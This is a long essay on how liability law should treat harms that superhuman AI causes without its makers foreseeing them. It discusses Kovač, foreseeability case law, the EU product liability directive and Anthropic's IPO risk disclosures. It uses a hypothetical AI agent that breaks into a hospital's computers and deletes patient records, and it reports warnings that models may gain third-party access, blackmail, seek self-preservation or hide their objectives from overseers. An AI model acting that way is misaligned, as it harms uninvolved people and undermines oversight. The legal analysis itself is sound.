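# Superhuman AI as a source of uncontemplated harms: how plausible it is soon, and what liability law should do

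## The question and the law behind it

Liability law determines who bears the cost when one party injures another. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose liability rules for robots, and legal scholars have argued ever since about how existing law applies to artificial intelligence. Part of that debate is about AI systems that outperform people and cause harm their makers never imagined.

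Suppose a company trains a system that is better than its own engineers at finding weaknesses in software, and gives it a permitted task. While working on the task, the system uses a method that none of those engineers had thought of, and as a result a hospital on another continent, which has never dealt with the company, loses its patient records. Who pays for the loss, and would the prospect of paying have made the company more careful?

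Superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best people, either in a particular field, as chess programs have done for decades, or across nearly all fields. A harm is uncontemplated if those responsible had not thought of that kind of harm, or of its link to what they were doing, when they acted. The law could make the company that trained the system pay for such a harm, or the business that deployed it, or the person who gave the instruction. It is harder to say how liability would encourage care. A company can weigh a risk its staff have thought of and spend money to reduce it, but it is much less clear what effect the threat of damages has on a risk nobody has thought of.

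### What tort law is for

The hospital's claim would fall under tort law, which makes people pay for wrongful or risky conduct that injures others outside a contract. It also governs whether a pedestrian can collect damages from the driver who hit her, or a village from the factory upstream.

Economists expect liability law to deter harm and to compensate victims. It deters because people who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell describes the liability system as an implicit insurer of accident victims, and he counts the expense of running it (lawyers, courts, the litigants' own time) as a further consideration. Ordinary insurance usually pays victims faster and more cheaply than a lawsuit does, so if compensation were the only aim, there would be little reason to have tort law. Economists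 therefore judge liability rules largely by how they affect behaviour before an accident.

The basic terms are these:

- Negligence is liability only for harm that follows from a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading his phone pays; a driver who was watching the road at a sensible speed does not.
- Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however careful the defendant was. A demolition firm pays for the neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution.
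- Product liability is the responsibility of makers and sellers for injuries from defective products. A kettle with faulty wiring burns its owner, and the manufacturer pays.
- Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, such as the cyclist's hospital bill and missed wages.
- Punitive damages come on top, as punishment and warning. A jury might award them against a carmaker that knew its fuel tanks caught fire and hid the fact.

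Negligence is the ordinary rule. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, and Shavell's example is the use of explosives.

### How the threat of paying works

In Shavell's basic model, x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm if the accident happens. More care lowers p, though each further dollar lowers it by less. The social aim is to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

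Suppose a quarry's blasting can do $1 million of damage to nearby houses. Without precautions, the chance of that damage is 10% per blast, so the expected harm is $100,000. Spending $20,000 on precautions cuts the chance to 4%, which brings the total cost of precautions and expected harm to $60,000. Spending $50,000 cuts the chance only to 3%, and the total rises to $80,000. Of these options, the quarry should spend $20,000.

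Strict liability gets a quarry to spend $20,000 on precautions by making it bear the cost of both precautions and expected damages, so the cheapest option for the quarry is also the cheapest for society. Under negligence, if a court treats $20,000 of precautions as reasonable care, a quarry that spends that amount owes nothing more, while one that spends nothing faces an expected bill of $100,000. The quarry therefore spends the $20,000 under either rule.

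Strict liability is much easier for a court to apply, though, because the court has only to observe the harm. Under negligence it must also work out what the right precautions would have been, for which it needs to know p(x), and then establish what the defendant did. The rules also affect how often the quarry blasts. Under negligence a careful quarry pays $20,000 a blast and leaves the remaining $40,000 of expected harm with the neighbours, so it will go ahead with a blast that is worth $30,000 to it, even though that blast costs society $60,000. Under strict liability it would bear the full $60,000 and would not go ahead. Shavell first published this result in 1980, and he extends it to any precaution that a court cannot easily see or evaluate, which the injurer has a reason to take under strict liability but not under negligence.

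Victims can sometimes reduce the risk too, as a hospital can by keeping its software up to date, but full compensation removes their reason to do so. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim cannot recover damages.

In Shavell's basic model, the parties are also strangers, or at least have no contract with each other. That assumption fits the hospital. A customer who dislikes a risky product can buy another one or hold out for a lower price, but someone who never dealt with the company can do neither, so liability may be the only private pressure on the company to protect her.

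This analysis assumes that the injurer knows p and h, at least roughly, and that is the assumption that causes trouble for AI. If nobody at the quarry has imagined that blasting could contaminate the local water supply, the quarry leaves that harm out of its calculation and spends nothing specifically to prevent it under either rule. A court may still make the quarry compensate the victims afterwards, but the prospect of liability mostly won't deter that particular harm. It might still make a firm more cautious in general, if the firm knows that surprises happen and expects to pay for them.

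### Why nobody writes an agent's conduct in advance

The system in the hospital case is an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders, as well as by producing text for a person to read. The legal scholars Petit and De Cooman (2020) discuss AI systems and robots together largely because both can "act upon the world", whether or not they have a body. When a program recommends a wrong drug dose, a doctor can still reject it before it reaches the patient, but an agent that enters the order itself bypasses that check.

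Lawyers use the word "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf, but the law does not treat AI as a person. An AI agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so any liability has to fall on the people or companies involved with it.

Engineers write the code that runs a neural network and the code that trains it, but they do not write out the system's conduct line by line. The network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, the network predicts text or attempts tasks, and the training code scores the result and adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have scored better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights produce useful behaviour. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the system will do in circumstances unlike those of its training. Developers find out mostly by testing, which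 covers only the circumstances they thought to test. A lawyer who asks who wrote the faulty instruction may therefore find that there was none.

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, Rachum-Twaig (2020) concludes from this sort of autonomy that the actions of AI-based robots are "almost inherently unforeseeable" and that neither negligence nor product liability offers an adequate framework for them. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a developer may be unable to predict a particular act and still have a fair idea of the kinds of things that go wrong. But it is easy to see why scholars doubt that rules made for products like kettles and activities like quarrying will carry over to AI.

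### Kovač's argument

Mitja Kovač, who works on law and economics at the University of Ljubljana, was among the first to set these doubts out at length. *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Kovač, 2020) begins with Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and Elon Musk's 2017 appeal to American governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Kovač is bothered that governments usually set up an agency years after an industry has done a number of bad things and the public has protested. He wants the rules in place before the bad things happen.

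Kovač starts from the 1985 European directive on product liability, which required an injured person to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. The EU has since adopted a replacement that expressly covers software. Kovač reads the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects, and infers that strict liability may not be enough to produce the right precautions, because future AI systems will learn from their own experience and behave in unforeseeable ways.

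That inference is missing a premise. A victim's difficulty in proving a defect is a reason to change the rules of proof, but it does not show that a company would take too little care if it had to pay for all the harm it caused, whether or not there was a defect. To show that, Kovač needs the premise in his title, that the defendants may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages or otherwise beyond the reach of a judgment.

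The article that followed a year later, Kovač's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), contains a tighter version. In outline:

1. An AI system that learns for itself may develop in ways its designers did not intend, and so cause harm they did not contemplate.
2. The people and companies behind the system expect to escape some or all of the liability, because they are judgment-proof.
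3. They therefore take too little care, and their victims go without full payment, so that tort law fails at deterrence and compensation together.
4. The law must therefore act beforehand, through ex ante regulation: rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, safety standards and audits.

Kovač warns only that the judgment-proof problem "might" undermine the two aims of tort law. He also advises against making AI a legal person and would instead fit it into existing legal categories. This advice is consistent with his warning, because a robot with legal personality but no money would itself be judgment-proof.

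The link between the first step and the second is weak, because unintended behaviour in a machine does not make its owner poor. Even a very rich company can fail to imagine a harm, and so take no precautions against it. A small start-up can foresee a harm and take the risk anyway, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Kovač treats these as parts of one problem, but they call for different remedies. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets would help with the start-up. The rich company needs a reason to look for harms it has not foreseen, through testing, monitoring and research into how its systems might misbehave.

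Safety rules could in principle demand all of this at once, which may be why Kovač had little need to separate the two cases, but anyone who would rather rely on the courts does need to. His fourth step also has a problem, because a regulator cannot write a specific rule against a harm that nobody has conceived of either. It can at most require the kind of searching and monitoring that might reveal such harms.

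### How capable the machines must be

Kovač is less clear about which AI he means. His abstract opens with "super-intelligent" AI, and the second part of his book is titled "Judgement-Proof Superintelligent and Superhuman AI". Superintelligence normally means something extreme. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses the word for AI whose intelligence far exceeds our own "across the board". Kovač's working definition in his article covers autonomous AI that can learn for itself, interact, make decisions, adapt to its surroundings and develop emergent properties (traits that nobody designed into it), but it does not require superhuman ability.

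Fairly modest programs can meet that definition. Kovač cites press reports of fatal crashes involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a self-driving Uber car. He also cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than a competitive market would allow, without communicating with each other. The algorithms learned this harmful behavior because it increased profits, though they were not intelligent in any general sense.

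The modest definition suits the argument better than the talk of superintelligence, because none of the four steps requires intelligence above the human level. They require a system that learns, a result its makers did not intend and a defendant who cannot pay in full, all of which existed when Kovač was writing. A legislator could therefore accept that liability law has a gap without taking a view on when, or whether, AI will surpass people in nearly all fields.

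Superhuman ability widens the gap. A system that outperforms its makers in some field can find routes to a goal that they would not have found, which makes them more likely to fail to imagine the harm. The same ability can also make the harm larger than the defendant can pay for. The hospital case requires only superhuman skill at finding software flaws, which a system could have while remaining mediocre at most other things. Kovač's urgency, however, depends on superintelligence across the board. He takes from Musk the idea that failing to regulate in time might be fatal, which would be implausible for a pricing algorithm.

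## When a harm counts as uncontemplated or unforeseeable

The company in the hospital case will probably argue that nobody could have seen the loss coming. That argument combines two claims. The first is that the harm was uncontemplated, meaning that the company's own staff never thought of such a harm. The second is that it was unforeseeable, which in law means that a reasonable developer in the company's place would not have anticipated harm of this kind. The first claim can be true even when the second is false. If the company's competitors all check their systems for a certain flaw and it never occurred to this company to look, the resulting harm is uncontemplated but foreseeable, and the company may well have to pay.

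### What the developer knew

"We did not know it would do that" can describe several states of knowledge, and what a developer can do about the danger differs greatly among them.

In the easiest state, the developer knows the odds. Suppose a program that reads chest scans misses 3 tumours in every 100 during trials. A developer who sells it to clinics that see 10,000 patients with tumours should expect about 300 misses. The developer can put numbers on both p and h in Shavell's model, and can compare the cost of a better program with the harm from those misses.

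Under ambiguity, the developer knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Human extinction is an example. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This figure is a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it, and another expert could reasonably give a very different one. But the estimate does show that the worst harm people attribute to AI is a contemplated harm, so if liability law fails to deter it, the main reason is not that developers failed to imagine it.

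A known kind of harm can also arrive by an unknown route, as the hospital's loss did. The company's engineers knew that a software agent could break into a computer and destroy data, but they did not know of the method it used.

Full unawareness goes further, because the developer has not thought of the act, the consequence or the link between them at all. Examples have to come from the past, since anyone who can describe a future one is no longer unaware of it. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described an unimagined act. They had set an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would oscillate, and one of the circuits it produced was a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It hurt nobody, but the possibility that the program would build a radio had not occurred to anyone. The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied illustrate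 a missing link. Before that research, a shopkeeper who installed such a program knew about the program and about price-fixing, but could easily have failed to connect them. A missing consequence would be a type of injury that nobody had yet recognised, as has happened with some drugs.

Kovač's word "uncontemplated" covers both unknown routes and full unawareness, though most examples in this debate are of unknown routes. The fatal crashes he cites belong in that group, since every carmaker knows that a car can hit somebody.

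The distinction matters because a developer can guard against an unknown route without discovering it. If the company runs its agent on a machine with no connection to the outside world, the agent cannot reach the hospital through any flaw, even one no human has found. A precaution against a wholly unimagined consequence is much harder to design, and economists need different formal models to analyze how liability affects incentives in that case.

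### One accident, several descriptions

All of this assumes that somebody can say which kind of harm an event belongs to. Here are some true descriptions of the hospital's loss:

- An AI system did something its makers had not imagined, and somebody suffered for it.
- An AI agent entered a computer that it had no permission to enter and destroyed data there.
- An AI agent entered a hospital's computer through an unpublished flaw in a backup program.
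- That agent deleted those records, by that sequence of commands, on that night.

Anything that fits a later description also fits the earlier ones, so adding detail can never raise the probability of a match. If thousands of agents work for a year, the probability that one of them fits the description drops from close to 1 for the first description to close to 0 for the last. Asking whether the loss was foreseeable therefore makes little sense until someone has chosen a description.

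Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events, calling it too remote or too novel. The law cannot accept either approach at its extreme. Every developer has contemplated that an AI may do something we have not imagined, and if that were enough, foreseeability would never exclude any harm. But requiring defendants to foresee the exact events would let even a drunk driver escape liability, since he could not have named his victim or the street.

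Courts have long chosen between descriptions of a harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal ignited floating cotton waste, which set the oil alight, and the fire destroyed much of the wharf. An older English rule made a careless defendant pay for all the direct consequences. The Privy Council in London, then the final court for such Australian appeals, rejected that rule in 1961 and held that the defendant must pay only for damage of a kind it could reasonably have foreseen. The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Oil fouling the slipways was foreseeable, but the Privy Council treated fire as a different kind of damage, so the wharf's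 owners lost.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire then sued and won in 1966. On the evidence in that trial, the Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and that nothing justified ignoring it. The wharf's owners had good reason not to produce such evidence in the earlier case. If the fire was foreseeable, their own welders had been careless to keep working above the oil, which would have defeated their claim under the local law of the time. The same fire was therefore held unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966. Whether a court finds an AI accident foreseeable could likewise depend on what evidence the parties have reason to present.

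*United Novelty v. Daniels*, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi decided in 1949, is the usual example of an ordinary harm that came about in a strange way. William Daniels was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater burned with an open flame. A rat ran out of one of the machines with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back. The vapour exploded and killed Daniels. His employer had surely never contemplated this sequence of events, but the court held it liable because a reasonable person expects gasoline fumes near a flame to explode, whatever brings the two together.

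Not every court draws the line between the kind of harm and the route by which it happens. English courts tried to in the 1960s, but their decisions are hard to reconcile. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was badly burned by an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of molten chemical. A minute or two afterwards, a reaction that nobody had known about made the vat erupt, burning a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal refused his claim because the judges thought that splashing was foreseeable but that the eruption was a different kind of event. Yet both victims were burned by something that everyone knew could burn people.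 A judge can define the kind of harm broadly or narrowly enough to reach the result he or she prefers.

One way to decide how broadly to describe the harm is to identify the precaution the defendant should have taken, then describe the harm broadly enough to cover everything that precaution would have prevented. Keeping gasoline away from the heater prevents an explosion whether the cause is a rat, a spark or a cigarette, so the description need not mention the rat. Disconnecting the agent from the internet prevents intrusions by any method, so the description need not mention the unpublished flaw. This test does not settle every case. Care in handling the oil would have prevented both the fouling and the fire in Sydney, yet the Privy Council still treated them as separate kinds of harm in 1961. But the test at least ties the description to something the defendant could have done, as deterrence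 requires.

In American negligence law, foreseeability comes up at several points in the same lawsuit. Abungu explains that a judge may first consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury then considers it when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty, and again when deciding proximate cause, the requirement that the injury be closely enough connected to the careless act.

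Courts describe the harm more broadly at some stages of a negligence case than at others. At the breach stage, the description is usually broad. Abungu cites an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi: two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Under proximate cause, courts consider the specific plaintiff's specific injury, and a claim can fail because the chain of events was unexpected. At the duty stage, states differ. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from that stage. Cardi's 2011 review of case law nationwide found that most states look at the plaintiff's particular injury or risk, others ask whether it fits a foreseeable class, and only a handful consistently reason in broad categories. The same accident involving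 the same AI agent could therefore reach a jury in one state and be rejected by the judge in another.

The victim has to be foreseeable as well, at least in some states. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty because she stood outside the area where it could have foreseen danger. A developer knows that an agent with an internet connection can reach any connected computer, so the hospital could be a foreseeable victim even though it is on another continent.

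### The claim that AI conduct is unforeseeable

Lawyers worried about this problem well before modern AI. In 1996 Curtis Karnow imagined a network of interacting programs controlling air traffic and asked who would be responsible for a crash. He doubted that the usual test of causation would work, because it depends on what a person could have foreseen, and no person could foresee how such programs would combine. Matthew Scherer argued in 2016 that AI can find solutions people would not consider, because it does not share the limits of human thinking. His example was a program for analysing breast cancer, which found that the tissue around the tumour cells predicted survival better than the cells themselves, contrary to what most doctors assumed. Yavar Bathaee, as summarised by Abungu, asks how anyone can expect a "reasonable person" to foresee what the system's builders could not. Rachum-Twaig's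 phrase "almost inherently unforeseeable" reflects similar reasoning.

The conclusion these writers share holds only if liability depends on whether the particular act was foreseeable, and the rat example shows that it often does not. Scherer's example also partly undercuts his argument, because people build such systems to get answers they would not have thought of. A company that sells a system for its surprising solutions has a weak claim that an injury from one of them was unforeseeable.

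Abungu turns this into a legal argument. He expects developers to argue in their defence that the causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure, and he replies that they produce the obscurity themselves through "abstraction choices". They prefer accurate and efficient designs over interpretable ones, and they let agents act without supervision. He argues that a company should not escape liability because of unpredictability it engineered. He therefore wants judges at the duty stage to accept, as a broad category, that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. He limits the proposal to bodily and psychological injury, so it would not help the hospital with its lost data, though it could help a patient who was harmed because the records were gone.

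Calling a system's opacity a "choice" is a stretch, because nobody knows how to build an equally capable system whose inner workings people can understand. Abungu acknowledges that researchers trying to reverse-engineer neural networks still have a very long way to go, partly because a single unit in a network can represent several unrelated things. The argument is stronger for autonomy. Developers do decide whether an agent can send money, run code on outside machines or work overnight unsupervised, and a developer who doesn't understand a system has more reason to be careful about what it is allowed to access.

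Abungu's proposal would still leave breach and proximate cause to the jury, on the specific facts, to keep liability within bounds. The novel-pathway defence would no longer end a case at the outset, but a defendant could still put it to the jury. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, addresses the jury stage and would hold a developer liable if it could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues note that it is unclear how courts will decide the question in AI cases.

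Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, reaches a similar position without relying on opacity. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, he traces the human decisions behind a system through five layers: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. At each layer he asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. In his view, a developer remains responsible for known kinds of failure even if it cannot predict every output. For example, if a company markets a chatbot for health advice, that intended use bears on whether the company should have foreseen dangerous misinformation, even though nobody chose the sentence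 that misled a patient.

Kovač concedes much of this when he grants that society already knows AI may act autonomously. Once that is common knowledge, autonomy alone cannot make a harm unforeseeable. His remaining argument is narrower than his title suggests, but more defensible. There may be harms of a kind nobody has thought of, and "known kinds of failure" do not help anyone foresee those.

Another difficulty is that the law asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen. People foresee ordinary dangers through common experience, which tells them, for example, that a brick dropped from a scaffold may hit someone. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that this instinct fails with AI, because AI systems sound like people but behave unlike them in unexpected ways. A user is therefore a poor judge of what a system will do. The developer could judge much better with time and proper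 testing, but has little incentive to do so, since the tests might reveal problems it would then have to fix or disclose.

Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. Developers could rebut this presumption with published analyses of how the model behaves and independent third-party tests across the uses people actually make of it. Courts would then ask what a developer would have foreseen if it had looked, rather than what it did foresee. The legal standard "should have known" has always allowed that question, but answering it requires some idea of what a proper search would have found, and for the newest systems there may be no settled practice to compare with.

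### What computability theory proves

Some writers think AI is unpredictable for mathematical reasons. If they are right, no amount of testing would help. They usually cite a short proof in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, which concerns AI that is superhuman in nearly all fields.

No procedure can take any program and any input and, in finite time, correctly determine whether running that program on that input will harm people. If such a harm-checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program T finishes on any input I. We would write a new program that runs T on I in a sealed simulation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would determine whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every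 program and input.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single checker is right about every program. This does not imply that there is some program about which every checker is wrong. Any program either causes harm on a given input or does not, so either a checker that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right about it. The theorem does not prevent anyone from understanding the particular system that a company is about to release.

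The proof also applies to ordinary software. No procedure can decide for every possible word processor whether it will eventually delete the user's files, but the makers of word processors can still foresee data loss. Engineers get round the problem by using checkers that may return "cannot tell" and rejecting any program that gets that result. In 2009 a team in Australia published a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. The theoretical barrier disappears if a program has a fixed limit on how long it may run, because one can in principle simulate it to the end.

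None of this makes a large neural network easy to predict. No frontier model has a proof like the one for seL4, nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough to use in such a proof, and simulating every possible conversation would take longer than the universe will last. But these difficulties are practical and may ease or get worse, so assessing them requires evidence about particular systems. For a legislature, the theorem implies only that approval should not depend on a universal test for harmlessness, since no such test will ever exist. The theorem matters even less to a court, because negligence law has never required a correct prediction about every program.

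### Dangers that science could not yet reveal

In some cases, no one could have known about the harm, or the defendant claims that no one could have. The New Jersey Supreme Court decided two such cases in two years and reached different conclusions.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers who had become ill from asbestos sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that the danger had been scientifically undiscoverable when they sold the product. The court refused to allow that defence, reasoning that strict product liability depends on whether the product was dangerous without a warning, regardless of what the maker could have known. Its argument about safety research is especially relevant to AI. What is known about a product's dangers at any time depends partly on how much the industry spends on such research, so making manufacturers pay for hazards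 they failed to discover gives them a reason to look. The court also wanted to spare juries a long and speculative inquiry into what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic that had turned a child's teeth grey. This time the court held that a drug maker must warn only of dangers it knew of or should have known of, given the information reasonably available at the time. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it held the company to the standard of an expert in the field and required it to prove that the information had been unavailable.

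For AI, that burden of proof may matter as much as the rule. The developer has the test results, training records and internal warnings, which an injured stranger lacks. If the developer must prove that nobody could have known of the danger, it has to open its files. The *Beshada* rule gives developers a stronger incentive to search for dangers, but it can also make them liable for dangers that no amount of searching could have revealed.

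The European Union mostly chose the same approach as *Feldman*. Under the development-risk defence in its 1985 product liability directive, a producer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained in 1997 that the test is objective. It considers the most advanced accessible knowledge in the world, so a producer is not excused by its own ignorance or its industry's usual practice. The directive let countries drop the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did.

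The replacement, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 11 keeps the defence and its objective standard but extends the period that counts. The manufacturer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market or while it remained within the manufacturer's control. This matters a great deal for AI because a developer that runs a model on its own computers and keeps updating it may remain in control for years, whereas a kettle manufacturer gives up control when it sells the kettle. A developer still in control cannot rely on ignorance at launch if researchers publish the flaw six months later. Countries can keep their existing exceptions to the defence, but can add new ones only for specific categories of product and only when the public interest justifies it.

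According to a recital in the new directive, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. This is close to a direct answer to Kovač, though recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding. How it fits with the development-risk defence again depends on how broadly the defect is described. The defect could be the model's potential to misbehave in conditions nobody tested, which everyone knows about, or the particular misbehaviour, which nobody had seen.

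Courts faced a similar question under the old directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test that could identify an infected bag. The High Court rejected the development-risk defence, holding that once a risk is known, the defence is unavailable even if nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995 over a reused mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. A frontier developer is arguably in the same position as the blood service, since it knows that some of its model's behaviour is bad but cannot say which. However, an English judgment does not bind courts in the EU. A developer would also answer that an infected bag contains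 one well-understood virus, whereas "bad behaviour" is hardly a defect until somebody specifies it.

The hospital could not claim under the directive in any case, because only natural persons can, and the directive covers lost data only if the data are not for professional use. An injured patient could claim for the injury, but the hospital would have to rely on national law.

### When the developer has published the warning

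On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares on the stock market. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives its length as 335 pages. Some of the 93 pages on risk list harms that a defendant might later want to call unforeseeable. Anthropic warns that its models could act against a user's original intent, for example by gaining access to third-party systems, which is roughly what happens in the hospital case. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company also warns that its agents might cause bodily injury, property damage or the release of hazardous substances.

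A plaintiff would read these passages to a jury. American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, and after this prospectus Anthropic could hardly claim it had never considered intrusion by an agent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the prospectus also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomy can lead to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, so no frontier developer can now credibly call such an intrusion unheard of, whether or not it has published a prospectus.

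Listing a risk in a filing, however, doesn't show how probable the company thinks it is. A company that sells shares in the United States has to describe the material risks, and investors may sue it over what it leaves out, so its lawyers include nearly everything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but it also counts 50,400 in the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, though few people worry about quantum computers. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic presents the passages about self-preservation and blackmail as a concern about advanced future systems, without alleging that Claude behaves that way now. A defendant would use that distinction to argue that the filing doesn't show it foresaw such harm from its current systems.

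In a negligence case, the warnings are close to decisive on whether the developer should have anticipated this kind of harm, at least where the passage is as specific as the one about third-party systems. "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is too broad to settle much, for the same reason as "something we have not imagined". On breach, the warnings prove that the company knew of the risk, but the plaintiff must still show which reasonable precaution it failed to take. A company that foresaw an intrusion and took every sensible step against it has not been negligent. Under strict liability the warnings would matter less, because the company would pay whether or not it had been negligent.

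A warning to investors also does not help the people at risk. A warning on a ladder gives its maker some protection from liability because the person who climbs the ladder can read it, but the hospital did not buy shares, read the prospectus or agree to anything. Anthropic's terms of use are meant to limit its liability, but contract terms generally bind only the people who accept them. The company also admits that its terms may not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident.

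If every warning a developer publishes can be used as evidence against it, a cautious lawyer will advise it to publish less and perhaps to investigate less, which is Rane's paradox again. Securities law, though, pushes companies that sell shares to the public towards disclosure. Silence also gains a company little if courts apply the objective standard and ask what a reasonable developer would have known. One developer's warning then becomes part of what all the others should have known, so a claimant could quote Anthropic's prospectus against a small start-up that has never written a risk assessment. This effect should be stronger in Europe, where the development-risk defence depends on all accessible knowledge.

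A few passages in Anthropic's prospectus concern the limits of the company's own foresight. Wang and Soni (2026), who reviewed the prospectus a month before its public release, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that it warns of unexpected capabilities that models sometimes develop during training. The company may discover these only after deployment and a significant safety incident. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

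This is about as close as a company can come to foreseeing that it will be unaware of some harms. No engineer can derive a specific safeguard from it, so it would be a poor basis for holding Anthropic liable in negligence for whatever happens next. It gives much better grounds for asking what the company did about the general problem: how slowly it released the model, how closely it monitored the model afterwards, and whether it could switch the model off.

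## How near superhuman AI is, and why forecasts differ

How often AI surprises its developers, and how much damage the surprises do, will depend partly on how far it outperforms the people who build and supervise it. Forecasts of when AI will surpass people range from next year to the next century. They spread so widely partly because people make four different claims under the same name:

- AI outperforms the best people in one field, such as finding flaws in software.
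- AI outperforms the best people in nearly all fields.
- AI can work for days or weeks without supervision.
- AI can do the research that produces better AI.

A chess program meets only the first, while an agent that worked alone for a month at the level of an average clerk would meet only the third.

Common definitions don't separate these claims. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. It also quotes OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition specifies which humans. Most people have little skill in mathematics or hacking, so AI could outperform the typical person in many fields while remaining well below the specialists.

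"Near-term" also needs a definition, and for this subject it makes sense to base it on how long the law takes to act. The EU's new product liability directive took four years to get from the Commission's proposal in September 2022 to the first products it covers. California's 2025 act on frontier AI, SB 53, went from a bill to a law in force in about a year. Lawsuits can be slower than either. Moody's, the credit-rating and risk company, describes a suit that a mother filed in October 2024 against the chatbot maker Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The following May, the judge ruled only that the case could go ahead. The two final judgments on the 1951 fire in Sydney Harbour came ten and fifteen years after the fire.

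Five years, which runs to the end of 2031, is enough time to pass most statutes or take an ordinary lawsuit through one appeal. Whether forecasts put superhuman AI in 2027 or 2030 makes little difference to a legislature, because a four-year process that starts now will finish around 2030.

### Superhuman skill in one field

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because a computer can check the answers. Tier 4, the hardest level of the research institute Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, has problems that can take specialists weeks. When Epoch released that level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, gives the model's score as 98%. That score calls for some caution, because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. Still, the problems come from so many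 specialties that probably no single mathematician could match it.

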